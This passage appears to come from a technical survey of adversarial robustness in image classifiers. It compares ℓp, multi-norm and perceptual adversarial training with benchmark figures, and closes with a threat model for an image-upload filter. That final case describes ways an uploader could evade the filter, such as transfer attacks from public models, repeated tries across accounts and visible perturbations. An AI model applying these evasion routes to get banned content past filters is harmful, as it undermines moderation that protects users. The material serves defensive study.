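Training against ℓ2 attacks helped against ℓ∞ attacks far more than the reverse. Geometry probably explains part of this. On a 224 × 224 image, an ℓ2 budget of 4.7 includes every change of up to 3.1/255 per value, which is most of the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker change a few values across the whole brightness range, which ℓ∞ training never covers.

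Defences against noise and warps overlap less. On CIFAR-10, Jordan and colleagues found that a network trained on ℓ∞ noise kept 38.1% accuracy under noise and 14.0% under warps. One trained on warps kept 23.9% under warps and only 0.4% under noise. Training on both gave 36.7% under noise and 24.3% under warps, so adding warps to noise training lowered accuracy under noise by only 1.4 points. Training on both also did slightly better under warps than training on warps alone, which does not support their conclusion that the best defence against any one attack is to train on that attack alone.

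The abstract of Talluri's 2026 review incorrectly reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. According to the paper's results section, 23.5 points is the average drop, over ten models, from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy on the worst norm. The gap between the average over norms and the worst norm is 11.2 points. Elsewhere the paper gives 23.5 points as the drop for a single model.

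The corrected figure is still a rough guide. Talluri tested ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10 and ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, but does not link the 23.5-point gap to a specific budget for each norm in the results section. The gap would grow with the ℓ1 budget. The finding that models trained on ℓ∞ attacks are weakest against ℓ1 attacks is easier to accept, because their training never includes large changes to a few values.

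### Training on several norms at once

The simplest way to cover several kinds of attack is to use all of them in training. Each training step can use one attack picked at random, the average loss over all the attacks, or the attack with the highest loss. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* compared these options on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, warps and recolouring. Union accuracy was 0.7% with random choice, 14.7% with the average and 21.4% with the maximum. Using the average or the maximum multiplies the training time by the number of attacks.

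Later methods try to reduce this drawback or balance the norms better. *Generalist++* (2025) lists several, including Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), which builds a single perturbation and at each step chooses the norm whose step raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports that its method reached a union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ of 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, the method reached 39.7%, with 73.6% clean accuracy, compared with a union accuracy of 35.8% for MSD. These gains are modest, and resisting three norms at once still has a substantial drawback.

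Union figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Generalist++* uses "union" for the average of its ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, so a model with accuracies of 60% and 40% would score 50%, although its true union accuracy is at most 40%.

The choice of budgets can also make one of the norms redundant. *S2O* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 models at 2/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only 0.43, so the ℓ2 budget contains every permitted ℓ∞ change. With an ideal attack, the models would in effect be tested against only two norms. The paper's second setting, with 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2, avoids this problem.

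### Kinds of change that training never included

A defender cannot list every future attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 and tested them on attacks that included optimised fog, snow and smooth warps. They scored each network against each attack over six sizes:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

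A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as one trained for the attack in question. The last column averages the scores for six attacks outside ℓ∞ and ℓ2:

| ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
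| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training on small ℓ∞ perturbations also helped against unseen attacks, but training on perturbations larger than 8/255 made the network worse against those attacks even as it kept improving against ℓ∞ ones. ℓ2 training did better against unseen attacks, with an average score of up to 50.7. A high rank in a table of ℓ∞ results may therefore partly reflect specialisation in ℓ∞ attacks.

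### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed a more general solution in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Instead of listing kinds of change, they trained on any change that stays within a set LPIPS distance, the network-based estimate of how different two images look:

minimise over θ: the average of [the maximum of J(x′, y) over all x′ with LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε]

Noise, warps and recolouring that look about equally strong have very different ℓp sizes but similar LPIPS distances, so a single LPIPS limit can cover all three. The search for adversarial examples during training penalises exceeding this limit, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Either the network being trained or a separate AlexNet computes the distance.

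The test budgets were chosen using a visibility study so that people would notice each kind of attack about equally often, with mixed success. At the medium budgets, people called 17% of the warped pairs "different", close to the rate for ℓ∞ noise, but they called recoloured pairs "different" much more often.

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks in the table above, but on ImageNet-100 it reached a union accuracy of 32.5% over them, compared with 12.3% for ℓ2 training. Its clean accuracy was 72.6%. On CIFAR-10, the version that computes its own distance had a union accuracy of 21.9%, about the same as training on the maximum of all four attacks, and took a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version reached 27.8%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

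There are two reasons for caution. First, the fast attack used in training can exceed its LPIPS budget, and when the researchers kept it within that budget, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on larger changes than the stated budget allows. Second, their strongest perceptual attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 model's accuracy to 2.4%. They describe this attack as imperceptible, but people called 27% of its image pairs "different" at the same budget, far more than for identical pairs.

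A later and harsher test, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), compared 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. It divided each model's accuracy on an attack by that of a small network trained on the same attack, then ranked the models by their average and by their worst result. In the worst-case ranking, a variant of perceptual training came first with a score of only 3.30 out of 100, and perceptual training itself came second with 3.04. Every model did worse than random guessing on its worst attack, which is possible because an attacker can make a classifier wrong almost every time but cannot make random guesses less accurate.

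The worst-case score is a severe test because it depends on a single attack out of 180. Average scores are higher. A model trained on three norms with extra data averaged 67.8, while one trained only on ℓ2 with a million generated images averaged 65.4 and had higher clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues also found that extra data raised the average for perceptual training but left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the network became weaker against smooth warps.

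### A worked case: an image-upload filter

Suppose a website uses a classifier to block banned pictures. The problem resembles one that Kang and colleagues mention, in which advertisers alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. A threat model for the website might be:

- **Goal:** get a banned picture labelled "allowed". With two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.
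- **Knowledge:** the uploader does not have the weights and learns only whether each upload went through, but can open several accounts and practise on public classifiers.
- **Permitted changes:** anything that leaves the content recognisable to viewers, including crops, borders, warps, new colours and visible noise.
- **Defender's limits:** a million uploads a day, of which staff can review about 1,000.

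The permitted changes have no norm limit, so a certificate for a small radius would add little. A diffusion purifier that takes 36 seconds per image would need more than 400 graphics cards running continuously, and the uploader might still evade it. A classifier trained on several kinds of change is a better starting point. The website should choose the classifier by union accuracy, and keep at least one kind of change out of training to estimate how well it will handle new ones.

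The number of attempts matters as much as the filter's accuracy. If the filter catches 95% of edited copies and the attempts are independent, an uploader has a 14% chance of getting one through in three tries and a 64% chance in 20. The website should therefore compare each upload with recently refused pictures across all accounts, and send near-copies to staff instead of giving another automatic answer. Staff review also helps users whose pictures the filter refused by mistake.

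Transfer attacks prepared on public models are still a serious gap, because the first upload may succeed and the monitor has nothing to compare it with. The uploader can also use a large, visible perturbation. If the website built its filter from a public model, the attacker can use that model as an even better substitute. The defences also don't cover new kinds of edit, or banned pictures that the classifier misses without any attack, until staff find examples and add them to the training data. The threat model also leaves out attacks with the opposite goal, where someone alters a harmless picture so that the filter refuses it when other people share it.
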